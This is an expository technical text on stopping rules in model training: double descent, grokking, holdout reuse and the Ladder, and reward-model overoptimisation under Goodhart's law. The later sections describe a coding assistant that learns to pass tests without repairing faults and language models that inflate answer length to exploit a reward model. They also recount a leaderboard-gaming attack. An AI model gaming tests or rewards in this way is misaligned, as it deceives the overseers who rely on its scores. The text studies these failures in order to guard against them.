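*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) analyses how models overfit late in training when developers repeat the same text, and how wrong labels affect the best time to stop. Random errors in the test labels add the same amount to every checkpoint's expected error, so they don't move the minimum. Random errors in the training labels change what the model learns, and even weak ones can move the minimum. Near its minimum at time t₀, a smooth loss curve is roughly a(t − t₀)² plus a constant. If training-label errors add a slope b, the minimum moves to t₀ − b/(2a). A developer who trains on the noisy labels but still stops at t₀ ends up with a loss b²/(4a) above the new minimum. For the same b, both the shift and this excess loss are larger when a is smaller, meaning the curve is flatter around its minimum.

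### A second descent

All these rules treat a long enough stretch without improvement as the end of useful training, but sometimes the held-out error gets worse for a long time and then improves again. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in image classifiers and calls it *epoch-wise double descent*.

*Deep Double Descent* trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Fifteen percent of the training images had deliberately wrong labels. In large enough networks, the error on new images first fell, then rose, then fell again. A patience rule would have stopped training during the rise and returned the network saved at the first minimum.

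Nakkiran and colleagues explain the pattern with *effective model complexity*, roughly the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes their hypothesis that this number grows as training continues. While it is well below n, the actual number of training examples, more training lowers the error on new examples. Around n, where the network can only just fit all its data, including wrong labels, more training can lower or raise the error. Well above n, more training lowers it again. This is a conjecture from experiments that gives no exact value for "well below", and *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) calls its own statement of it informal.

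Later work has narrowed the conditions for double descent, the most important of which is wrong labels. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that more label noise raises the peak between the two descents. When *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) repeated a double descent experiment without the wrong labels, the effect disappeared.

Whether test error falls a second time also depends on the size of the network. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained image networks of different widths with 20 percent wrong labels. Networks above a certain width showed the second descent, but narrower ones did not show it within 4,000 epochs, so training them that long would have wasted compute. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little relevance in practice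 because common measures such as early stopping make it unlikely. It adds that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. That argument is mostly about double descent as networks get larger, so it is weaker evidence about long runs of a single network.

The second descent matters to a stopping decision only if it goes far enough below the first minimum to justify the extra training. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) notes that earlier work gave no exact criterion for when fitting the remaining wrong labels stops doing harm. Looking for wrong labels is probably better than waiting for a second descent. The repair team has wrong labels if its training tests reject correct patches or accept faulty ones, as many of the tests in OpenAI's audit did. Correcting those tests would remove the most likely cause of a rise after the first minimum,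 and it would improve the assistant even if no second descent would have followed.

### Grokking

A flat curve can also precede a large improvement even when no labels are wrong. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. They trained it on half of all possible equations and held out the other half.

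The network answered almost all of the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving held-out equations until step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before its second descent, so a patience rule on this loss would have kept a network from around step 100, when its answers were hardly better than guesses. To avoid this while checking every 1,000 steps, the team would have needed a patience of well over 100 checks. Monitoring accuracy instead wouldn't have helped much, because accuracy was nearly flat over the same period.

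Power and colleagues chose this run to show how extreme the delay can be. They used half the equations and turned off *weight decay*, a common technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights towards zero. Grokking typically occurred when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could learn the operation. With larger training sets, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network trained on about 25 to 30 percent of the equations, and in that range using 1 percent less data increased the median time to learn by 40 to 50 percent.

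But many flat held-out curves never improve. For one of the formulas, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training equations but did not learn to solve held-out ones within the training budget, even with 95 percent of all equations in the training set. Before any improvement begins, a patience rule has much the same evidence whether or not the curve will later rise, namely perfect training accuracy and poor held-out accuracy, so the held-out curve alone cannot justify waiting.

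Researchers have since found similar, though usually smaller, delays outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although the effect was fairly weak and required a slightly unusual training setup. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) works out a simplified model in which the delay depends on the network's starting weights, the strength of the real pattern, the regularization (measures such as weight decay that discourage overfitting), and the ratio of examples to input dimensions. In this model, the network can learn nearly the right pattern while leftover effects of irrelevant inputs keep its accuracy below the required level.

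Grokking is harder to define in language models, because each text usually appears only once in training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) therefore divided grammar questions by how much related material the model had already been trained on. It followed models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on five points of grammar. Accuracy became high on the familiar group first and on the other group later. The delay is real in these small models, but their training text may have included other sentences that used the second group's rules. This evidence is therefore weaker than Power and colleagues', whose network was not trained on the held-out equations in any form.

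*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* adds that improvement can come at very different times on different tasks. The repair team therefore has a reason to plot the score separately for each kind of job. A score that stays at 64 percent could mean that nothing is changing, or that the assistant is getting better at database faults and worse at web pages. If there are few jobs of each kind, though, most of the movement in the separate scores will be noise.

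### When early stopping cannot help

Double descent and grokking are cases where stopping early loses a later improvement. *No Free Lunch for Early Stopping* (Cataltepe, Abu-Mostafa and Magdon-Ismail, 1999) proves that stopping at a fixed training error above the minimum increases the expected error on new examples, assuming a uniform prior over models with the same training error, so that all such models are equally probable. *Incorporating input information into learning and augmented objective functions* (Cataltepe, 1998) states that the result is exact for general linear models with any number of examples, and asymptotic for nonlinear ones, meaning it holds only in a limit.

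A model with a single weight w illustrates the reason. Suppose its training error is 1 + (w − 3)², and training starts at w = 0 and moves up towards 3. The training examples are a chance sample, so the weight that is best for new examples, w*, may not be 3. Suppose w* is either 2 or 4. These two weights have the same training error, so the uniform prior makes them equally probable. If the error on new examples is 1 + (w − w*)², stopping at 2.5 compares with training to the end as follows:

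| Final weight | Error if w* = 2 | Error if w* = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (stopped early) | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 (trained to the end) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Stopping early gains 0.75 if the best weight is 2 but loses 1.25 if it is 4. The same argument applies with many weights. For every possible best model on one side of the training minimum, there is an equally probable one on the opposite side. Moving away from the minimum brings the learner closer to one and further from the other. With a squared error, the loss is larger than the gain.

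The proof is sound, but its premise rarely holds in practice. In the example, stopping early is better on average as soon as the probability that w* = 2 exceeds 62.5 percent. Training usually begins with small weights, and stopping early keeps them small, which helps if the best weights tend to be small too. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) examines a case like this, in which both the true weights and the noise follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Under that assumption, no method can do better than training with the right penalty on large weights, and early stopping does almost as well. The technical report version of *No Free Lunch for Early Stopping* (1998) states that methods that penalise complexity are equivalent to early stopping with a certain non-uniform prior.

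There is also a more general reason to doubt uniform priors. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that nearly all datasets drawn uniformly at random would be complex, with no short description. Real problems produce simple datasets far more often, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. They argue against a uniform prior over all learning problems, which isn't exactly Cataltepe and colleagues' premise, but their argument makes any assumption that simple and complex answers are equally probable hard to defend.

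The theorem also does not cover most rules in this section, because it assumes that the learner has only the training set and stops at a fixed training error. A held-out set provides additional information. If w* is 2, the held-out error will tend to rise after w passes 2, so the team can stop. If w* is 4, the held-out error will tend to fall until w reaches 3, so the team can keep training. Cataltepe accepts that early stopping can help when there is information beyond the training set, but the theorem does rule out the belief that stopping early is beneficial in itself, whatever the problem.

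### Weighing the next stretch of training against its price

Patience and Prechelt's rules measure how long a run has gone without improving. They don't account for the cost of further training or the value of an improvement. A team that can estimate both should stop when the expected gain from continuing falls below that cost.

Suppose the next block of training costs the repair team $4,000, and every extra point on the held-out jobs is worth $5,000 to it. The team has records of ten earlier runs that were at a similar stage, with a gain of one point at the last check. In five of those runs the next block added nothing, in three it added one point, and in two it added two points. The team can always go back to its best checkpoint, so it counts any fall as zero. The expected gain is

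0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 points,

which is worth $3,500. This is less than $4,000, so the team should stop, if it only considers the next block.

But continuing also gives the team the option to continue again. Suppose that in the two runs that gained two points, the block after that added three more, and that in the other eight it added nothing. If the team sees a two-point gain, it should then buy another block, for a further profit of 3 × $5,000 − $4,000 = $11,000. Otherwise it should stop. The value of continuing now is

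−$4,000 + $3,500 + 0.2 × $11,000 = $1,700,

so the team should train on. A small chance of a late improvement can justify a block that doesn't pay for itself. This is how a team could take grokking seriously without waiting forever: it would need an estimate of how often a late rise occurs and how large it is.

The calculation is only as accurate as the value the team assigns to a point on the surrogate. If the team estimates from its follow-ups that a one-point rise in jobs solved raises lasting repairs by only half a point, each surrogate point is worth $2,500. The value of continuing is then −$4,000 + $1,750 + 0.2 × ($7,500 − $4,000) = −$1,550, so the team should stop after all.

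Streeter (2019), in *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization*, solves a related problem exactly. A developer wants a network that reaches a target accuracy and can start any number of runs, each with randomly chosen settings. The question is when to give up on a run and start another. For a stopping rule τ, let q(τ) be the probability that a run reaches the target before the rule ends it, and c(τ) the average cost of a run. If K is the expected total cost until some run succeeds, then

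K = c(τ) + (1 − q(τ)) × K, so K = c(τ) / q(τ).

If a run fails, the developer starts over with a new one. The best rule therefore has the highest q/c, or success per unit of training. Streeter proves that no policy does better, even one that pauses runs and returns to them later.

Dropping weak runs early can be worthwhile even if it loses some good ones, because it saves so much training on the bad ones. Suppose one run in ten reaches the target, always at epoch 50. Running everything to the end takes an average of 50 / 0.10 = 500 epochs per success. If the developer instead drops the weakest 70 percent of runs after 10 epochs, and this eliminates one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded, the average run takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 epochs and the probability of success falls to 0.09. Each success then takes an average of 22 / 0.09, or about 244 epochs.

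The probabilities come from earlier learning curves. Streeter treats each recorded curve as equally likely and arranges the curves in a tree that branches where their accuracies differ. At any point in a new run, the curves that match it so far give the chance of success and the training needed to find out. To find the best rule, Streeter sets a trial penalty r for each unit of training and looks for the rule with the highest score, q − r × c. If that score is positive, r is too low and the algorithm raises it. Otherwise, the algorithm lowers it. At the final r, the best rule scores zero, and the developer continues a run only while its chance of success justifies the remaining training.

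On image-classification problems, this policy reached a target accuracy up to 13 times faster than random search and up to three times faster than a rule that ends any run with below-median accuracy. Streeter got these results only with an accurate set of earlier curves. The policy also needs a target on the surrogate, so it quickly finds a network with a high held-out score, but that network may not do well on the true objective.

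Forecasts of this kind are least reliable when a developer most needs them. Prechelt found that the later course of a held-out curve seemed rather unpredictable from its first part, and that curves from different training situations behaved very differently. Earlier stopping decisions can also bias the records. If a patience rule had ended all ten of the repair team's earlier runs at the first flat stretch, their curves would contain no late improvements, and the team would estimate the chance of one as zero. To learn how often late improvements happen, the team has to let some runs continue well past the point where its rule would have ended them.

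## Checking the same held-out set many times

The patience rule and Prechelt's rules both keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score. On average, that score overstates the checkpoint's true performance, even when the held-out examples are a perfect random sample, because choosing the best score favors checkpoints that happen to do well on those examples.

### Why the best score is too high

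Suppose a team tests checkpoints on 40 pass-or-fail tasks, and every checkpoint really solves half of all such tasks. A single score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 points, and is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the team tests 14 of these checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because the team selected it partly for its luck. The highest of 14 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.70 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint would look about 13 points better than it is.

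The errors are not independent in practice, because all the checkpoints attempt the same tasks. If the 40 tasks are easy, every score rises together, without favoring any one checkpoint. Only the luck that differs between checkpoints creates a bias. For equally good checkpoints near 50 percent, the correlation between two scores is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of tasks on which their outcomes differ. The bias is then √(2q) times what it would be with independent errors.

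| Equally good checkpoints tested | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, outcomes differ on 12.5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 14 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 10 points |

If the checkpoints are equally good, the team loses nothing by its choice and is wrong only about how well the chosen checkpoint performs. When they differ, luck can also lead the team to choose a worse one. Yevgeny Seldin, in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after seeing one shot from each. With enough poor archers in the trial, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be picked over a good archer.

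### A margin for T checks

Hoeffding's inequality limits how lucky a score can be. If a team tests one fixed checkpoint on n independent examples, the probability that its score exceeds its true success rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). With T checkpoints, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum, T exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted risk δ gives

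ε = √( ln(T/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the T scores is too high by more than ε. This includes the score the team chooses, however it chooses. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin ε is 0.039 for one check, 0.062 for a hundred and 0.078 for ten thousand. The repair team has checked four times on 200 jobs, so its margin is 10.5 points. Its score of 64 percent supports a claim of at least 53.5 percent on jobs of the same kind.

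The formula ignores the correlation between checkpoints, so it is pessimistic. For 14 checkpoints on 40 tasks, it gives 27 points, about twice the average excess when errors are independent. Part of that difference comes from the 95 percent confidence level.

It also requires that the held-out set had no influence on the checkpoints. A single run usually meets this condition because training never uses the held-out examples. The run would have produced the same checkpoints with any other held-out set, and the scores only determine which checkpoint the team keeps. The condition fails if the team lowers the learning rate whenever the held-out score stalls.

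Under the same condition, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery*, prove a guarantee for early stopping when a learner reconstructs a matrix from noisy measurements. The training error keeps falling, while the reconstruction first gets better and then worse as the learner fits the noise. Holding back some measurements and keeping the reconstruction that fits them best gives an error of the smallest order that any method can guarantee. The number of measurements to hold back grows only with ln T. They use the same approach to restore a single image, holding back some of its pixels.

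### Runs of unknown length

A patience rule doesn't fix T in advance. If a budget caps the run at 100 checks, the team can use T = 100 even if it stops earlier. Otherwise it can divide the permitted risk among all the checks that might ever happen, giving check t a share of δ / (t(t + 1)). Since 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), the shares add up to exactly δ over an endless run. The margin for a checkpoint kept from check t is then

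√( ln(t(t + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

Seldin compares this adaptive stop with a fixed stop, whose score is unbiased because the team chose the epoch beforehand, and with keeping the best of T epochs (a best-of-T stop). These are the margins in points for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05:

| Check that produced the kept checkpoint | Fixed stop | Best of 100 | Adaptive stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
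| 10 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The adaptive stop has a smaller margin than the best-of-T stop if the best checkpoint comes early. For t ≤ T and δ ≤ 1/2, its margin is at most √2 times as large, because t(t + 1)/δ is at most (T/δ)² and so the logarithm at most doubles.

Seldin suggests applying patience to the score minus the margin instead of to the raw score. A checkpoint from check 100 would then have to beat one from check 10 by 1.6 points to count as an improvement.

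Shares of δ/2^t also add up to δ, but they would widen the margin at check 100 from 7.8 points to 19. With 1,000 examples, the margin would pass 100 points before check 2,900, and after that a better score could not improve the guarantee. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the margin would take on the order of e^n checks to pass 100 points, which is more than any run will make.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

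Most teams reuse a held-out set across runs. The repair team might use the scores from its first run to choose the data and learning rate for the second, and the scores from the second to design the third. The later checkpoints then depend on the held-out set, so the team has to count every checkpoint that could have come up if the scores had been different, not just the ones it tested.

With 1,000 examples, a score can take 1,001 values, so 99 earlier scores could lead to 1,001^99 different hundredth models. Replacing T with that number gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. This margin grows with the square root of the number of checks instead of the square root of that number's logarithm.

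This is a worst case, but a contestant could deliberately come close to it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests where entrants submit a list of yes-or-no labels and see their score on a hidden public set. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote for each label. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists scored on 4,000 labels produce a final entry that appears 61 percent accurate, but would score 50 percent on any other labels because it contains no knowledge of the problem.

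An analyst can get a similar result without cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Each record had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, which seems like a sensible precaution, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63 percent on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50 percent.

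### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst may look at the training set freely but can only ask the program about the held-out set. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, the program

1. computes the answer on the training set and on the held-out set;
2. compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added random noise;
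3. returns the training answer if the difference is below the threshold;
4. otherwise returns the held-out answer with noise added, and reduces a budget B by one;
5. stops answering when the budget runs out.

The analyst learns only that the two answers agree or, when they don't, sees a result with enough noise to hide any single held-out record's contribution. The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*, which limits how much replacing one record can change the probabilities of a program's outputs. An analyst who sees only such outputs can't fit a classifier to the quirks of particular records. For a fixed budget, the number of held-out examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of questions.

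The theorem's constants are large, however. To answer 100 questions to within 10 points at 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. Using a fresh set for every question would take about 41,500 in total. With 10,000 questions, the reusable holdout needs fewer examples than fresh sets do, 2.1 million against 6.5 million. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation, a threshold of 0.04 and the same 10,000 held-out records were enough to prevent the overfitting.

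If a large network has memorised its training examples, the training and held-out answers differ at every check, and each check uses up some of the budget. The theorem allows the first guesses to come from any source other than the training set, so a team could use a small second held-out set if it has one.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method is simpler and aims to give an accurate score only for the best model so far, rather than for every model. When a new model arrives, the program computes its held-out error. If that error is lower than the best published error by more than a set step, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it publishes the old best error again.

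Suppose the repair team uses a step of three points. Its four scores of 58, 61, 63 and 64 percent correspond to errors of 42, 39, 37 and 36. The Ladder publishes 42, then 42 again, because 39 is not more than three points lower. The third error, 37, is low enough, and the Ladder publishes it as 36 after rounding. The fourth error is also 36, so the published value stays the same. The team therefore sees scores of 58, 58, 64 and 64.

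Under the Ladder, the published error can fall at most about 1/step times, and a repeated value gives the analyst almost no information to fit to. Far fewer sequences of answers are possible than with exact scores, so the formula for the margin over T checks can be used again with this smaller count of sequences. With 10,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the margin for the last submission is 68 points with exact scores and 16 points by the Ladder's theorem with a step of five points.

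Blum and Hardt also offer a version with no step to choose, which publishes a new error only if it is lower than the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between the two models. They call this test heuristic because it doesn't correct for the number of submissions. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle machine-learning contest, and the rankings hardly changed. This is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed, because there had been little overfitting in that contest.

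It has known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples its guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the held-out set is small, as a set of 40 or 200 tasks is.

### Less overfitting than the theory allows

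In practice, years of reusing the same test sets have done surprisingly little damage. Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on new images and found that later models gained slightly more on these than on the old ones, the opposite of what overfitting to the old set would cause. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, where each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one. The best model scored 2.9 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and the weakest scored 12.5 points lower.

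This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. As Recht and colleagues say, the new test sets would show the same pattern if reuse had inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount. To detect such inflation, they would have needed a second sample from exactly the original source.

Kaggle contests come closer to that. During a contest, entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data, but the final ranking uses a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred contests and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plotted public and private scores over the course of many contests. The two scores generally moved in parallel, though with considerable variance, and in some contests the gap between them was large.

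Several things may explain why repeated checking does much less harm in practice than in theory. Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is already using something like the Ladder. A patience rule that ignores small improvements is also something like the Ladder. Competing models also tend to fail on the same examples, as Blum and Hardt saw among the top 50 submissions in their contest, and this reduces the bias just as it does for checkpoints of one run. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, so its record doesn't show that unlimited reuse is safe.

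This offers little reassurance to a team with a few dozen agent tasks, because CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the contest that Blum and Hardt studied all had thousands of test examples. With 40 tasks, choosing among 14 checkpoints can produce a serious bias even without adaptivity.

Language-model leaderboards are somewhere in between. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, a score near 80 percent has a standard error of 1.8 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions of a model and published the best score, that score would be about 2.8 points too high if the versions' errors were independent, or 1.4 points too high if any two versions had different outcomes on 8 percent of problems. Either error could easily change the order of neighbouring models, but both are too small to explain the benchmark's six-point rise in six months. The leaked items and faulty tests that OpenAI reported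 in 2026 seem a bigger worry there.

### Watching a comparison as the results come in

The margins above apply to many checkpoints tested on one fixed set. A team may instead want to compare two frozen checkpoints on a steady supply of new jobs, checking the result after every job and stopping as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level isn't valid here, because each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the checkpoints are equally good and the team keeps looking for long enough, it is practically certain to get one.

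A test built as a bet stays valid however often the team checks the result. Suppose the repair team suspects that its newest checkpoint is worse than an older one, and would stop training and go back to the older one if so. It runs both on each new job and ignores jobs where both succeed or both fail. The team starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 4/3 whenever only the older checkpoint succeeds, and by 2/3 whenever only the newer one does. If the older checkpoint is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each of the remaining jobs, so the capital doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a team that always stopped betting at 20 would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a game that isn't in its favour.

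Suppose the older checkpoint has won 15 jobs and the newer one 6. An ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.04, and a team relying on that test would stop training here. But the capital is only (4/3)^15 × (2/3)^6 = 6.6, so the team continues the comparison. At 30 wins to 14, the capital is 19.2. The older checkpoint wins the next job, which raises the capital to 25.6, so the team stops training and keeps the older checkpoint. If outcomes differ on 15 percent of jobs, the comparison has taken about 300 jobs.

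The team can run similar bets against every possible value of the older checkpoint's share of wins, not just one half. The values whose bets haven't yet reached the limit form a range, which usually narrows as jobs come in. A series of ranges C₁, C₂, … for an unknown quantity θ is a *confidence sequence* if

P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only for a single n chosen beforehand. The weights 1/(t(t + 1)), where t is the number of jobs so far, also produce a confidence sequence, but a much wider one. After the 45 jobs in the example, the margin would be 34 points on an observed share of 69 percent, so the team could not yet have decided.

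All of this requires new jobs. If the team ran the bet on the 200 jobs it had already used to choose one of the checkpoints, that checkpoint would start with an advantage and the game would no longer be fair.

### A reserved set

The simplest protection is to set some examples aside and not use them until the choice is final. If the repair team has 400 suitable jobs, it can use 200 to decide when to stop the run and which checkpoint to keep, then freeze that checkpoint and run it once on the other 200. This gives an unbiased estimate for that kind of job, with the margin of error of a single check, no matter how many checkpoints and earlier runs the team considered. The drawback is that the team can use only half of its jobs to make the choice.

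A set is no longer held out once the team acts on the result and tries again. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes in a heading that what matters is how a set is used, whatever it is called.

A team that expects to need more than one attempt can set its pass mark to allow for them. Suppose it wants to claim a success rate of at least 50 percent and allows itself three attempts. Someone outside the team keeps the 200 reserved jobs and replies only "pass" or "fail", and the first pass ends the process. Before its second attempt, the team has learned only that the first checkpoint failed, and before its third, only that the first two failed. However it responds to those failures, it has only three checkpoints to count, so T = 3 in the margin for T checks. The pass mark is 121 jobs out of 200, compared with 118 for a single attempt. If the keeper reported exact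 scores, the team could adjust its next checkpoint to them and this count would no longer hold. After a third failure, the team needs new jobs.

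## Stopping when the learner is trained on the surrogate itself

The repair team's reserved jobs guard against choosing a checkpoint that was just lucky on particular jobs, but an assistant that has learned to pass tests without repairing the fault can still score well on them, because the same trick works on jobs it has never tried. This is a serious risk if the team rewards the assistant for passing tests during training and then uses the number of tests it passes to decide when to stop.

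### Goodhart's law

The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) credit the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

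Developers of language models often use a *reward model* as the measure. This is a network trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Suppose that longer answers in its training sample were usually better because they contained more information. The reward model then gives longer answers higher scores, which at first improves the learner by making its shortest answers fuller. But training keeps adding length until the answers are longer than any in the sample, and the reward model has no data showing that such answers are worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they have seen this happen, with trained models writing very long answers where people would prefer a short one.

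Testing on new prompts does not reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers. The learner has acquired a habit that the reward model overrates, and it applies that habit to every prompt.

### The overoptimisation curves

A researcher has to measure the true score throughout a run to find where it peaks. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, and optimised language models against the smaller reward models, recording the gold score as they went.

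They measured how far a model had moved by the *KL divergence* from the starting model. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, then

KL = average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over answers y from the trained model.

It is zero if the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat. The curves use its square root, d.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the starting model writes n answers to each prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Nobody retrains the model, but the picked answers have a different distribution, with a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. The gold scores, counted from zero at the start, fitted these curves:

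- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast the true score rises at first and β is how fast the surrogate loses its value.

The best-of-n score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The score there is α²/(4β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

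Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. These values are invented, but the number of answers follows from the KL formula.

| Answers per prompt | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Stopping at 10 answers, which is far too early, still achieves 83 percent of the possible gain. Going from 147 answers to 1,000 loses only 5 percent of that gain, so a team using this method has to overshoot by a lot to do much harm.

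Errors in the constants matter more in reinforcement learning because the peak depends on them exponentially. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. A team that estimated β as 0.4 would expect the peak at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and would lose about 18 percent of the best possible gain by training that far.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that this curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward. But a quadratic in d fitted those data about equally well, so the exact shape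 remains uncertain.

The rise and fall is better established than any formula for it, but every one of these peaks was measured on a stand-in for the true objective. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. To use the curves, a team also needs values of α and β for its own reward model, which it can get only by measuring the true score, or a stand-in, at several distances.

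### Setting a limit on the distance

A team that can't locate the peak can still limit how far the learner moves. Many developers do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the learner's KL divergence from its starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the learner settle closer to the start, which they compare to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

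A limit on KL divergence that suits one optimization method doesn't suit another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither the surrogate score nor the gold score. The size of the learner mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

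The limit should also depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the gain in a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the probability that an answer is relevant to a new prompt. The ceiling combines two constraints. A learner that stays within K nats of a starting model that contains no information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't help the learner do better than pick the best relevant answer among them. The best of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above average.

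The useful limit K therefore grows with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. The ceiling on the gain grows even more slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues' formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gold score, but the gold score again came from a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters. The ceiling also shows only that the data cannot support any further gain beyond K, not that the true score falls there.

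A team can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues consider a run in k equal stretches, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

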